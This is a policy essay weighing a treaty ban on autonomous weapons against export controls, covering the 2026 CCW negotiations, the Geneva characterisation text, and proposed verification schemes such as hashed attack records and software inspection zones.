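# Definition and verification in the choice between banning autonomous weapons and controlling exports

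## Two ways to limit autonomous weapons, and the argument for preferring export controls

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a human operator performing either step. A remotely operated weapon also has no crew, but a person orders every attack over a communication link. Many drones now in combat fall between the two. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), semi-autonomous drones that humans still control, though very remotely, are killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. Activists cited by the Associated Press in KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* believe that armed drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few places, though not widely.

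Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than ten years, under the name "lethal autonomous weapon systems". They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty to which states can add protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts has done the detailed work.

Many states want a treaty that prohibits at least some autonomous weapons. Some people doubt that such a ban can work and consider export controls more practical.

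A prohibition binds only the states that join it. Depending on its wording, they agree not to develop, acquire or use the weapon, which restricts their own armed forces. Most proposals in Geneva have two tiers. They would ban some systems and regulate the rest, for instance by requiring human control, meaning that a person is involved in an attack. "Ban" is used here as shorthand for both tiers.

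An export control is a national rule that requires a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to a foreign recipient. Governments can coordinate their lists, but each issues or refuses its own licences. The rule governs only what leaves the country, so a state could refuse every application to sell autonomous drones abroad and still field as many as it liked.

A software update can turn a remotely operated weapon into an autonomous one, or at least one that can act autonomously when somebody selects that mode, without changing its exterior. For example, the operator of an armed drone might watch video from its camera, pick a target and order the attack. After an update, the drone could use the same airframe, camera, radio and warhead, but recognise a target in the camera image and attack without the operator, even when jamming has cut the radio link.

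| What happens with the update | Under a prohibition | Under an export control |
|---|---|---|
| A state installs it on its own forces' drones | A breach, if the state is a party | No effect, because nothing leaves the country |
| A company sells updated drones abroad | A breach, if the company's state is a party and the treaty covers transfers | The company needs a licence, if the drone or its software is on the list |
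| A company emails the update to a foreign army that already owns the drones | As for the sale | The company needs a licence, if the software is on the list, but there is no shipment for customs to open |
| A foreign army's own programmers write the update | A breach, if their state is a party | No effect, unless they drew on listed software or know-how from abroad |

Lawyers call the emailed update an intangible technology transfer, meaning an export with no physical shipment. The category also includes downloads, remote access and teaching.

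### The argument in steps

The argument for preferring export controls starts from the fact that the updated drone looks like the old one. The reconstruction below combines claims that people hold separately, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole argument to any one person.

1. A ban needs a definition, that is, a binding statement of which systems it covers, precise enough to decide disputed cases.
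2. A ban needs verification, that is, a means by which the parties can check that the others comply.
3. Autonomy lies in software, which is hard to define and which an inspector cannot see. A ban on autonomous weapons can therefore have neither a definition nor verification.
4. Export controls avoid both problems.

Therefore governments should prefer export controls to a ban.

Supporters and opponents of a treaty agree that a definition is needed. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Austria, a leading supporter of a treaty, calls for a protocol "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". The United States, which opposes binding rules, said at the same meeting that agreeing on even a description of these weapons had taken so long because the technology moves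 fast and a description can easily be too broad or too narrow. For example, a rule against every drone that can follow a target by itself would cover models whose operator still has to order the strike. A rule against drones without an operator would miss the updated drone, which keeps its radio and still has somebody watching the screen.

The need for verification is more debatable. States can agree to a rule without inspections, and whether they should depends on how much a state would gain by cheating and how soon the others would notice.

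The argument depends mostly on the claim about software, which combines two separate claims, that autonomy is hard to define and that an inspector cannot see it. A treaty could state precisely that a person must approve each attack, but an inspector standing next to the drone still could not tell whether anyone does. Evidence that states can agree on wording is therefore not evidence that they can check compliance, and the reverse is also true.

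The weakest claim seems to be that export controls avoid these problems. Someone still has to list which software needs a licence, and licensing officers have to find out when that software is emailed abroad. If inspectors cannot verify a treaty's limits on software, the argument for export controls needs to explain how licensing officers could enforce theirs. Export controls also don't cover weapons that are never exported. Anna Hehir, who heads work on military AI at the Future of Life Institute, a non-governmental organisation that campaigns for binding rules, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are "easy to purchase or even to create", including for individuals and criminal groups. Licensing might hinder purchases, but it would do little to stop someone building a weapon at home from parts and software they already have. A treaty between states could affect that person only indirectly,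 through the laws its parties pass.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also depends on export controls achieving enough of what people want from a ban. They might satisfy someone who fears that autonomous weapons will reach militias or hostile governments. But they do nothing about armies that build their own, which matters to someone who objects to any army letting a machine decide to kill. A government also doesn't have to choose between the two, since it can license exports while it negotiates a treaty.

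### What the Review Conference decided in November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every few years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Supporters of a treaty had seen it as the time to move from discussion to negotiation. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), had urged states to use the conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol. On 22 October, a coalition of 50 states led by Ireland proposed a timetable. An expert group would negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol the same year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

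The conference overran its Friday deadline and ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November with a pledge to develop new rules within two years. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that the agreement left open whether those rules would be legally binding. Experts are to "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and report back in 2028.

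*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting, though its judgements are partisan because Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its operative parts were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which nobody seemed able to explain, and overnight it was reduced to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still spoke of negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. The removal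 of the prohibitions and restrictions deserves more notice than it got. The experts now have a mandate with no settled legal force and no commitment that the result will prohibit anything.

Switzerland, which had chaired the conference, welcomed the result as "a significant step forward" in a foreign ministry release that Ziegler (2026) reposted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. But the ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a binding treaty.

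### Who wanted what, and on what grounds

About 100 states favoured binding rules. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 halfway through the week, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Seven of them had formally proposed negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Several softened their positions in the final hours for fear of leaving with nothing, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, which draws on reporting by Politico. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had publicly expressed the same concern on the Friday, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026): "We cannot leave the table with empty hands."

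Russia opposed a negotiating mandate throughout. On the first day it objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union, and delegates had to continue in informal meetings. The United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Israel also opposed binding rules. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey resisted binding rules too.

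European states disagreed. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the treaty's firmest supporters, while Britain opposed it. France and Germany shifted. Both joined the October call for a strict negotiating mandate, but at the conference France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Switzerland had told the September meeting that it wanted a binding instrument but would accept a mixture of binding and non-binding parts.

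None of this explains why the objectors objected, and their reasons matter more to the argument for export controls than their number. If the treaty had failed because of problems with definition and verification, that would be strong practical evidence for the first three premises.

The September transcript is the best public evidence, because the decisive bargaining in November took place behind closed doors. In September, Russia said that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. It added that these weapons have advantages under that law, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. It did not argue that the weapons were impossible to define or that a ban would be impossible to verify.

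The American case was similar but less blunt. The United States wanted more time to work out how existing rules apply, with voluntary exchanges among states about their practice. Its position on definition had, if anything, softened. It praised the experts for agreeing a few days earlier on a characterisation, a working description that does not fix the scope of any later treaty, and called it flexible and clear. It did not mention verification. According to Bot Mutiny, Washington largely prefers to leave controls to individual states. These are controls on a state's own weapons, in line with the law of war, not export licences. Neither Russia nor the United States proposed export controls as the alternative to a treaty.

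The United States and France both noted that the experts had failed to agree on when and how a state should review a weapon's legality after modifying it. This bears directly on the drone, because a software update that removes the operator is such a modification. France also listed "verification measures" among the contents of the experts' report, but did not explain what they were or treat verification as an obstacle.

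Other cautious states had different reasons. Japan and South Korea wanted rules that the major military powers would accept. Singapore thought a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons did not join. India asked that no framework impede legitimate research or peaceful use of the technology. This concern about dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, would apply at least as strongly to export controls on software as to a ban on weapons.

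The objectors' stated reasons may not be their real ones. The Associated Press, in the report that KSL carried, described Russia and the United States as wanting more freedom to develop such weapons, and a government with that aim has good reason to argue that existing law is adequate. Still, the main objectors did not publicly base their case on definition or verification. Solving both problems would presumably not sway a state that sees no need for new restrictions.

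The November deadlock gives a different reason to favour export controls, which the four premises leave out. Any state can block a decision in the CCW, whereas a government can require export licences on its own as soon as its legislature allows it. Treaty supporters can also get around the objectors by negotiating elsewhere without them, as Løvold and others now urge. Singapore's warning about absent military powers applies to that route, and also to export controls, since a buyer refused by one country can try another supplier.

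## Defining an autonomous weapon: definition, characterisation and human control

The first premise is that a ban needs a definition, and people have long doubted that anyone can supply one. Wyatt, in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, calls defining these weapons arguably one of the major obstacles to an effective international response, whether regulation or a ban. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, still lists the definition among the main disagreements in Geneva and thinks the experts might not reach consensus.

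On 4 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text "defining" lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called it only a working characterisation. How much the agreement proves depends on the difference between a definition and a working characterisation.

### Definition, characterisation or a rule on human control

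A definition specifies which weapons belong to a class. The CCW already has such a definition in its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. A laser rangefinder can also damage eyes, but it remains legal because it wasn't designed to do so.

A characterisation doesn't fix exactly which weapons count as autonomous, and a rule on human control can work without a characterisation. Such a rule might require a person to choose each target, or to limit the area and duration of an attack, and it could apply to both a torpedo and an AI-guided drone.

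The experts' mandate led them towards a characterisation. The CCW's parties had asked for "elements of an instrument" without deciding what sort of instrument, so the experts had no treaty whose scope they could fix. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), they had also concluded in that report that a characterisation must allow for future technology. They were also short of time. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript of the debate on 31 August, Ireland calls the search for a watertight text before negotiations futile and wonders whether such language exists. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye, which unlike Ireland opposes a treaty, joined the consensus on the basis that the characterisation was descriptive and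 left later understandings open.

That is a reason to discount the consensus somewhat, since states agree more easily on non-binding wording. The text also came to attach fewer consequences to that wording. Under the December 2025 draft, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring systems that cannot comply with the law of war. On 3 September the chair dropped the paragraph on manufacturing. According to the United Nations transcript, some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Armenia would have liked the revised text to address transfers.

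In *Stepping back from the brink* (2020), the political scientist Frank Sauer argued for asking which steps of an attack the machine performs by itself, above all selecting and engaging the target, and what a person has to do, rather than looking for a category of weapon. Arms control has usually dealt with countable objects such as tanks or missiles, but autonomy is a way of carrying out certain functions, and almost any weapon can acquire it. Sauer's aim is a binding obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force.

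This avoids having to decide whether the updated drone is a different type of weapon from the old one, but the rule must then specify how much control is enough. The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is vague. Its list of measures is more useful. States should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and the system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement. Türkiye said in September that such language creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

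Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has treated the missing definition as a more important problem. He and Michael Horowitz pointed out in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) that people talk past each other without an agreed definition. Some picture a simple munition that searches an area and attacks what it finds, while others picture a machine with something like human intelligence. Sauer's approach reduces this confusion but doesn't remove it, because two delegations can agree that a machine must not "select" targets and still disagree about whether a mine selects a ship.

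The Geneva report combines a characterisation of autonomous weapons with requirements for human control. Those requirements apply only to systems that fit the characterisation, so its wording still matters a good deal. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described the July version as "a workable and principled definition" and the foundation for everything that followed.

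### From the December draft to paragraph 25

The characterisation is in paragraph 25 of the adopted report. The international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes its opening in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The characterisation keeps the three functions from the December draft but changes most of the text around them.

| Element | December 2025 draft | Text adopted on 4 September 2026 |
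|---|---|---|
| What makes up the system | Weapons and technological components in a "functionally integrated combination" | Weapons and technological components "operating together" |
| What it does | It "can identify, select, and engage a target" | It is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Lethality | Only a sub-paragraph, under which non-lethal use does not exclude a system | The opening adds "in a way that results in loss of life" |
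| The missing human | No intervention by "a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention by "a human being operating the system" |

The chair thought that "operating together" conveyed the same meaning as the old wording, which referred to functional integration, but Sari doubts it. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so the old wording excluded the station. The new wording describes a looser relationship. In a network of sensors, computers and weapons, different parts may find, confirm and attack a target on different days, and it may not be possible to tell in advance which combination counts as the autonomous weapon. Read literally, the characterisation might cover a sensor merely because it could contribute to an attack, and states might then have to review the sensor's legality as they would a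 weapon's.

This also blurs what had seemed a fairly clear boundary between autonomous weapons and AI decision-support systems, which recommend targets to people. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, had noted that the draft wording would not cover decision-support systems. That presumably still holds where a person has to act on the recommendation. But if the software can also send its recommendations directly to a gun, the software and the gun together can carry out the whole sequence.

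### The disputes in the final week

On 31 August the chair proposed describing components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage. Britain wanted to restore "can", and Germany, Japan, Norway, Canada and Belgium agreed the next morning, according to the United Nations transcript. Israel preferred "to" because it tied the components more clearly to the functions that characterise the system. The choice matters most for weapons with several modes. Under "to", a manufacturer could argue that its drone falls outside the definition because it operates to carry out a human's orders and its autonomous mode is for emergencies, whereas "can" would cover the drone because it has that mode.

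The adopted phrase, "capable of", settles this in favour of the broader reading. Before adoption, the chair recorded the group's understanding that capability governs the whole description and that neither design purpose nor primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on those criteria but did not adopt them, and Ireland had objected to "designed to" as a loophole. The group therefore deliberately departed from the blinding-laser protocol's approach.

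The argument about lethality was partly about the name of the talks. South Korea, Israel, Greece and Japan supported adding "with lethal force", while Norway, Canada and Denmark preferred "force" alone. Belgium feared that the addition would exclude cyber weapons and weapons meant to be less than lethal. Panama pointed out that the law of war also protects civilians from injury and their property from damage. The opening of the characterisation now includes "loss of life", but the words "capable of" apply to that phrase too. So a drone that can kill falls within the characterisation even when its user sends it to wreck an empty truck, while a device that can only throw a net over another drone probably doesn't.

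The disputes over paragraph 25(a) were harder. The chair explained that its first sentence keeps a system within the definition when people have set only the potential targets or their characteristics, such as "tanks", and that its second excludes a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets".

Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia wanted "group of specific targets" instead, as the ICRC had suggested. Bangladesh explained that a "specific group" might let the system pick individuals from a broader category, whereas a group of specific targets meant that a person had determined every member. South Korea thought a second "specific" before "targets" was redundant. Norway gave the example of a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road, where the operator has identified the convoy but not each tank.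 On Norway's reading, the chair's wording excludes an attack on that convoy from the characterisation. Three named combatants in different parts of the battlefield would not count as a specific group, although a person had picked each of them. This is odd, but it follows from treating a group as something that is together in space and time.

The chair's explanation on 4 September broadly supports Norway's position. Under it, a particular formation that the personnel have identified counts as a specific group, but a class of objects within which the system itself decides what to attack does not.

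Brazil wanted the exclusion in the second sentence to apply only if people had also determined the moment and circumstances of the attack. Adding this condition would narrow the exclusion, so the definition would cover more systems. Ireland supported the idea because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the further it travels. For example, refugees may join a convoy that was purely military when the operator assessed it.

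Israel replied that what mattered was who determines the target, not when the weapon strikes. China noted that passively triggered weapons have existed since the First World War, and that their operators cannot know the exact moment of engagement. It said that requiring operators to determine that moment would make the definition cover many weapons that are not autonomous. Several compromises followed. Britain suggested "circumstances", the United States "timing of attack", and Singapore "anticipated circumstances", since nobody can determine the weather or what an enemy does. The chair's closing explanation of a specific group mentions neither time nor circumstances. Ireland's worry is serious, and under that explanation the exclusion does not address it.

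### The wording applied to five weapons

The table applies the adopted opening and the chair's explanation of the sub-paragraphs to five weapons, and a delegation could contest most of the results.

| Weapon and task | Likely result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A naval mine that reacts to a ship's sound and magnetic field | Within the characterisation | A ruling that reacting to a signal is not identifying or selecting |
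| A ship's close-in gun that fires automatically at approaching missiles | Within it | Proof that the gun could not kill anyone |
| A loitering munition that circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar | Within it | A crew that sends it against one radar they have already located |
| A drone ordered to attack the convoy on that road | Outside it | A requirement that a person choose each tank |
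| The updated drone, with an operator who still orders every strike | Unclear | A decision on whether the exclusion concerns the weapon or the attack |

Mines show how vague "identify" is. An old contact mine explodes when something bumps into it, and it would be strange to call that identification. A modern mine may compare a passing ship's noise with stored patterns and ignore fishing boats. Paragraph 25 does not specify where between these two a trigger becomes a selection. The ICRC avoids the problem in a further prohibition it proposed, on autonomous weapons triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. This wording does not depend on what counts as identification, but it protects only people and would not cover a mine that reacts only to ships.

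A capability test could cover even the close-in gun, which a ship normally uses against missiles that carry no crew. Few people object to a ship defending itself this way, but if the gun could also shoot down a piloted aircraft, it is capable of killing and meets the test regardless of its primary function. The December draft allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later, and such a gun would be an obvious candidate.

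Whether the radar-hunting munition counts as an autonomous weapon depends on its orders. The United States made the same point in 2020 about a missile, which can count as semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on its use. Suppose a pilot sees an enemy ship on the radar screen and fires an anti-ship missile at it. The missile's seeker only has to find the ship that the pilot chose. If the pilot fires the same missile into a stretch of sea to hit whatever warship is there, the missile selects the target. Its hardware and software are identical in both attacks. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons accordingly classifies a weapon by whether it is meant to engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected.

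### Capability or use

Paragraph 25 mixes the two tests. Its opening is based on what a system can do, while the exclusion depends on what people did before a particular attack. These tests conflict for the updated drone. The drone can attack without its operator, so it meets the opening test even if the army that owns it never switches that mode on. Yet the exclusion seems to apply whenever the operator picks the target. If the exclusion covers only that attack, the drone's classification can change from one attack to the next. If classification depends on capability alone, the drone is permanently an autonomous weapon, and so are many weapons that soldiers always use under human control.

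The rule attached to the definition determines whether this breadth does harm. Under a rule requiring human control, the army with the updated drone already complies. Under a ban on possession, it would have to scrap the drone or remove the software, and navies might have to give up their close-in guns. A broad capability test therefore suits the regulatory tier of a treaty much better than the prohibitions. The prohibitions would need a narrower class, such as weapons that target people, or systems whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. The December draft already prohibits the use of such systems.

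A use test excludes weapons that people control properly, but outsiders would struggle to apply it. When a drone hits a tank, the video looks the same whether somebody chose that tank, chose its convoy or told the drone to attack any tank it found. To find out which happened, outsiders would have to check the orders and records of the army that launched it, which is a problem of verification. A capability test is easier in one respect, since engineers could put the drone on a test range and see what it does without an operator, but they would learn only about the software installed that day.

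In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) propose what they call a behaviour-based definition, which covers only autonomous weapons that use modern AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. They single out these weapons because they think they bring risks that conventional autonomous weapons do not, including unanticipated escalation and poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings. They want regulation to follow how AI models behave.

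This gives tidier results on the same cases. The traditional mine, the close-in gun and the radar-hunting munition are mostly excluded, because they follow fixed rules or match a signal against a stored one. The updated drone is included if a trained neural network recognises its targets. The convoy case now depends on how the drone distinguishes a tank from a truck, rather than on who chose the group.

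The narrower class would exclude a crude drone that dives on the nearest source of heat, although such a drone may be worse at sparing civilians than one with a good neural network. Japan and Nigeria both praised the Geneva text for being neutral about technology, and a neutral definition would not exclude the drone for lacking modern AI. Manufacturers could also argue for years about the line between modern AI and older image processing. To apply it, an inspector would have to know what kind of program recognises the targets, which is not visible from the drone's exterior.

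## Checking compliance when autonomy is in the software

Nobody can confirm by inspection that an armed drone is unable to attack on its own. Both people who doubt a ban and the researchers who have worked longest on verifying one make this point. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Jürgen Altmann, a physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, explains that an inspector would have to read the drone's control software, which armed forces would consider much too intrusive. Even if they allowed it and the software passed, they could upload another version afterwards.

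*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) suggests that autonomy may amount to one checkbox on the operator's screen, and that an army could change its software back within minutes of an inspection. It could also do this across a whole fleet. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) points out that updating software is far easier than building more missiles or nuclear enrichment plants.

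States also seem unlikely to share their code. On 4 September 2026, as the experts in Geneva were finishing their report, Türkiye said that nothing in it should be read as requiring states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye said this even though the report is not binding, so it would presumably resist sharing them with inspectors under a treaty.

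Altmann reports that the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". But the commission also proposed looking for technical means of verification, so it evidently thought the problem might be solved.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, are more pessimistic. They examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and asked how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses look alike, and if the technology is also widespread, a close look reveals secrets about other activities. Civilian and military nuclear plants look alike, but they are isolated from other activities, so states have accepted intrusive inspections of them. Drones since 2006 have had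 both problems. Vaynman and Volpe put them in a "dead zone" with cyber weapons and space technology. In space, the superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face insurmountable challenges.

Vaynman and Volpe's measure doesn't quite fit this ban. A drone carrying a missile is plainly military, but an inspector needs to tell apart two versions of the same drone, one autonomous and one not. Inspection could still expose secrets, since the software that recognises tanks for one weapon may do so for several others. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing behaviour instead of capabilities, which means responding only after the damage is done.

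Another option is to ban something visible, so that inspectors don't have to examine software. Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be best for verification, because inspectors can see guns, bomb bays and the attachment points under a wing. However, around 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon. Scharre and Lamberth mention a narrower version, in which states that fear swarms of small drones hunting people would ban all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, not only the nuclear-armed ones. A ban on small armed drones now looks unrealistic, since Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones, according to Kallenborn's *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025).

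### Checking the attack instead of the weapon

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes checking after an attack whether a person ordered it, rather than trying to prove that the weapon has no autonomous mode. Under the proposed treaty, a human would have to select each target and decide on each attack by an uncrewed weapon, and an international treaty body would collect evidence of this. The description below includes some details from Altmann's later account.

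1. Each state registers its remotely operated weapons with the treaty body.
2. During an attack, the control station records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. The weapon records its own data, including the moment it fires. The state keeps both records.
3. A device at the control station computes a hash of the record, which is a short code that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the record produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from it. The device stores the hash with the time of the order to attack. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box", because its design is public.
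4. The control station immediately sends this hash and time to the weapon. A second glass box there stores them beside the weapon's own hash and firing time, which shows that the two were in contact.
5. Inspectors periodically collect the hashes, or the treaty body downloads them over a secure channel. Anyone who stole them would learn nothing about the attacks.
6. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the treaty body selects some attacks and asks for the original records. It computes the hashes again and compares them with the ones it already holds.

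The state never has to show anyone its source code, so Türkiye's reservation would not rule this out. Armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks, and Altmann expects the additional cost to be negligible compared with that of the weapons.

### One attack and its records

In a hypothetical attack on 3 March, an operator marks a truck on the screen at 14:02:05 and orders the strike at 14:02:20. The drone's glass box records a missile launch at 14:02:21. The console's glass box hashes its record of the attack, producing 7C41 (a real hash would be much longer). The drone receives a copy, and inspectors collect the hashes from both ends on 20 March. In October the treaty body asks for the original records.

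| What the army did | What the treaty body finds in October |
|---|---|
| Ordered the strike at 14:02:20 and handed over the full records | The console record gives 7C41 again, and the order comes before the launch |
| Cut four seconds from the video before handing it over | The video gives B09E, which does not match |
| Let the drone attack by itself, then had somebody press the button at 14:02:30 | The order comes nine seconds after the launch |
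| Let the drone attack by itself and made a video of an operator in September | The drone's glass box has a launch at 14:02:21 but no hash from a console |
| Had somebody press the button at 14:02:20 without looking at the screen | The hashes match and the times are in order |

A matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the record since the glass box sealed it. The record could have been misleading from the start, so the careless button press passes the test. To catch the late button press, the treaty body also needs two clocks that agree to within a few seconds, and the army holds both.

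### How many violations an audit would catch

The treaty body would need to examine only a sample of attacks. Suppose it gives each attack an independent 5% chance of an audit. If the army committed 50 violations, the treaty body would miss all of them with probability 0.95^50, so its chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. With only five violations, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. To have a 90% chance of catching at least one of the five, the treaty body would have to audit about 37% of all attacks.

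These figures assume that reviewers recognise every violation whose record they examine, and that a missing record counts as a violation. If missing records didn't count, an army could hide violations by discarding the records. If reviewers recognised only half the violations they examined, the 92% would fall to 72%.

The workload seems manageable even in a large war. A 5% audit of a million attacks would cover 50,000 records. At half an hour each, 15 people could review them in about a year.

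Random audits would probably expose an army that routinely attacks autonomously, but are poor at finding a few cases, so the treaty body would also need to investigate suspicions. Altmann suggests looking for reactions that seem too fast for a person, or swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control. Witnesses and online material could also provide leads.

### Ways around the records

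The careless button press is the hardest case because it is partly a problem of definition. Gubrud and Altmann asked whether an operator with only one group of possible targets on the screen could just say "Go". They wanted an unmistakable action to start each attack, and another to select the target wherever there is any ambiguity. They also wanted the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. These requirements are much stricter than the "context-appropriate" control in the December draft, and they would rule out many systems in which AI proposes the targets. The recordings would help enforce whatever standard states chose. If an operator approved thirty targets in a minute, a reviewer could see that on the video, but states would have to settle in the treaty whether it counts as control.

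An army could also fake the whole record by feeding the glass box false video as the attack happens. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They propose making forgery harder, for instance by having the weapon work only with physical keys that the operator and commander must guard. Altmann conceded in 2024, eleven years after the scheme was proposed, that researchers still needed to study cheating systematically, which is a serious gap.

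A state can leave the glass box out of a weapon it never registers, and no audit of the collected hashes will reveal that weapon's attacks. The treaty body would have to learn of them from witnesses, foreign intelligence or wreckage.

Lost radio links are a different problem, because they affect honest armies too. Suppose the operator orders a strike and the enemy jams the radio a second later. The drone fires as ordered but never receives the console's hash. Under heavy jamming, an honest army would have many incomplete records, and a dishonest one could blame jamming for the incomplete records of its autonomous attacks.

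Obeying the rule would also be a military disadvantage under jamming, since a drone that had lost contact with its operator could not look for a new target. Submarine warfare offers a discouraging precedent. Lamberth and Scharre recount in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that maritime law required submarines to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship. Germany tried to comply at first in the First World War, but this exposed its submarines even to lightly armed merchant ships, and the restraint did not last. The rule failed because it was too dangerous to follow, even though violations were obvious without inspectors.

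Many drones crash into their targets, destroying themselves and the weapon's glass box. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, where the glass box would compute and store both hashes. This is much less persuasive than the original design, because both hashes are now stored in one place under the army's control. Altmann says the rules for such weapons still need to be worked out. This should be done early, since cheap one-way drones are the most likely candidates for autonomy.

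Finally, a state could keep an autonomous mode ready for a major war, and its records would show full compliance until it switched the mode on. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge this risk, but argue that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive development and testing, which would be difficult to hide on a large scale. This is plausible for a swarm that has to coordinate hundreds of aircraft, but much less so for a crude weapon. Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that it was already possible to convert a remotely controlled drone to fire when simple software recognised a pattern.

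### Inspecting part of the code, and examining wreckage

Inspectors might be able to find a hidden mode without reading all of a drone's software. A drone contains many subsystems, such as navigation, fuel management and weapon release. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes that the state open only the relevant ones, called "verification zones". The rest would stay closed as "quarantine zones", and inspectors would assume that they contain AI.

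To check that a drone cannot fire without a person, an inspector would examine the weapon-release subsystem and trace where its instructions come from. A short program, the checkpoint, would filter every instruction entering that subsystem. The drone would fail if an order to fire could come from a quarantine zone, and pass if such an order could come only from an open subsystem under human control. The inspector would not have to see the navigation code.

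A checkpoint would address an autonomous mode kept in reserve, which the glass boxes cannot detect before somebody uses it. But current drones do not have such checkpoints. Mittelsteadt expects armed forces to introduce the changes gradually as they develop new systems, and warns that more transparency brings more risk of hacking. The checkpoint would also control firing better than target selection. In one version, an AI in a closed zone can send target coordinates to the weapon but cannot order it to fire, so a person still has to press the button for a target the AI may have chosen.

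The state could still replace the code after the visit. Mittelsteadt proposes keeping a hash of the approved software so that inspectors can later detect changes, although this would only deter tampering, not prevent it. Lamberth and Scharre discuss devices that alert inspectors to any change, and code fixed in hardware. They add that continuous monitoring could backfire, because if an army updated its software just before a conflict only to make it work better, its neighbours might conclude that it was breaking the treaty.

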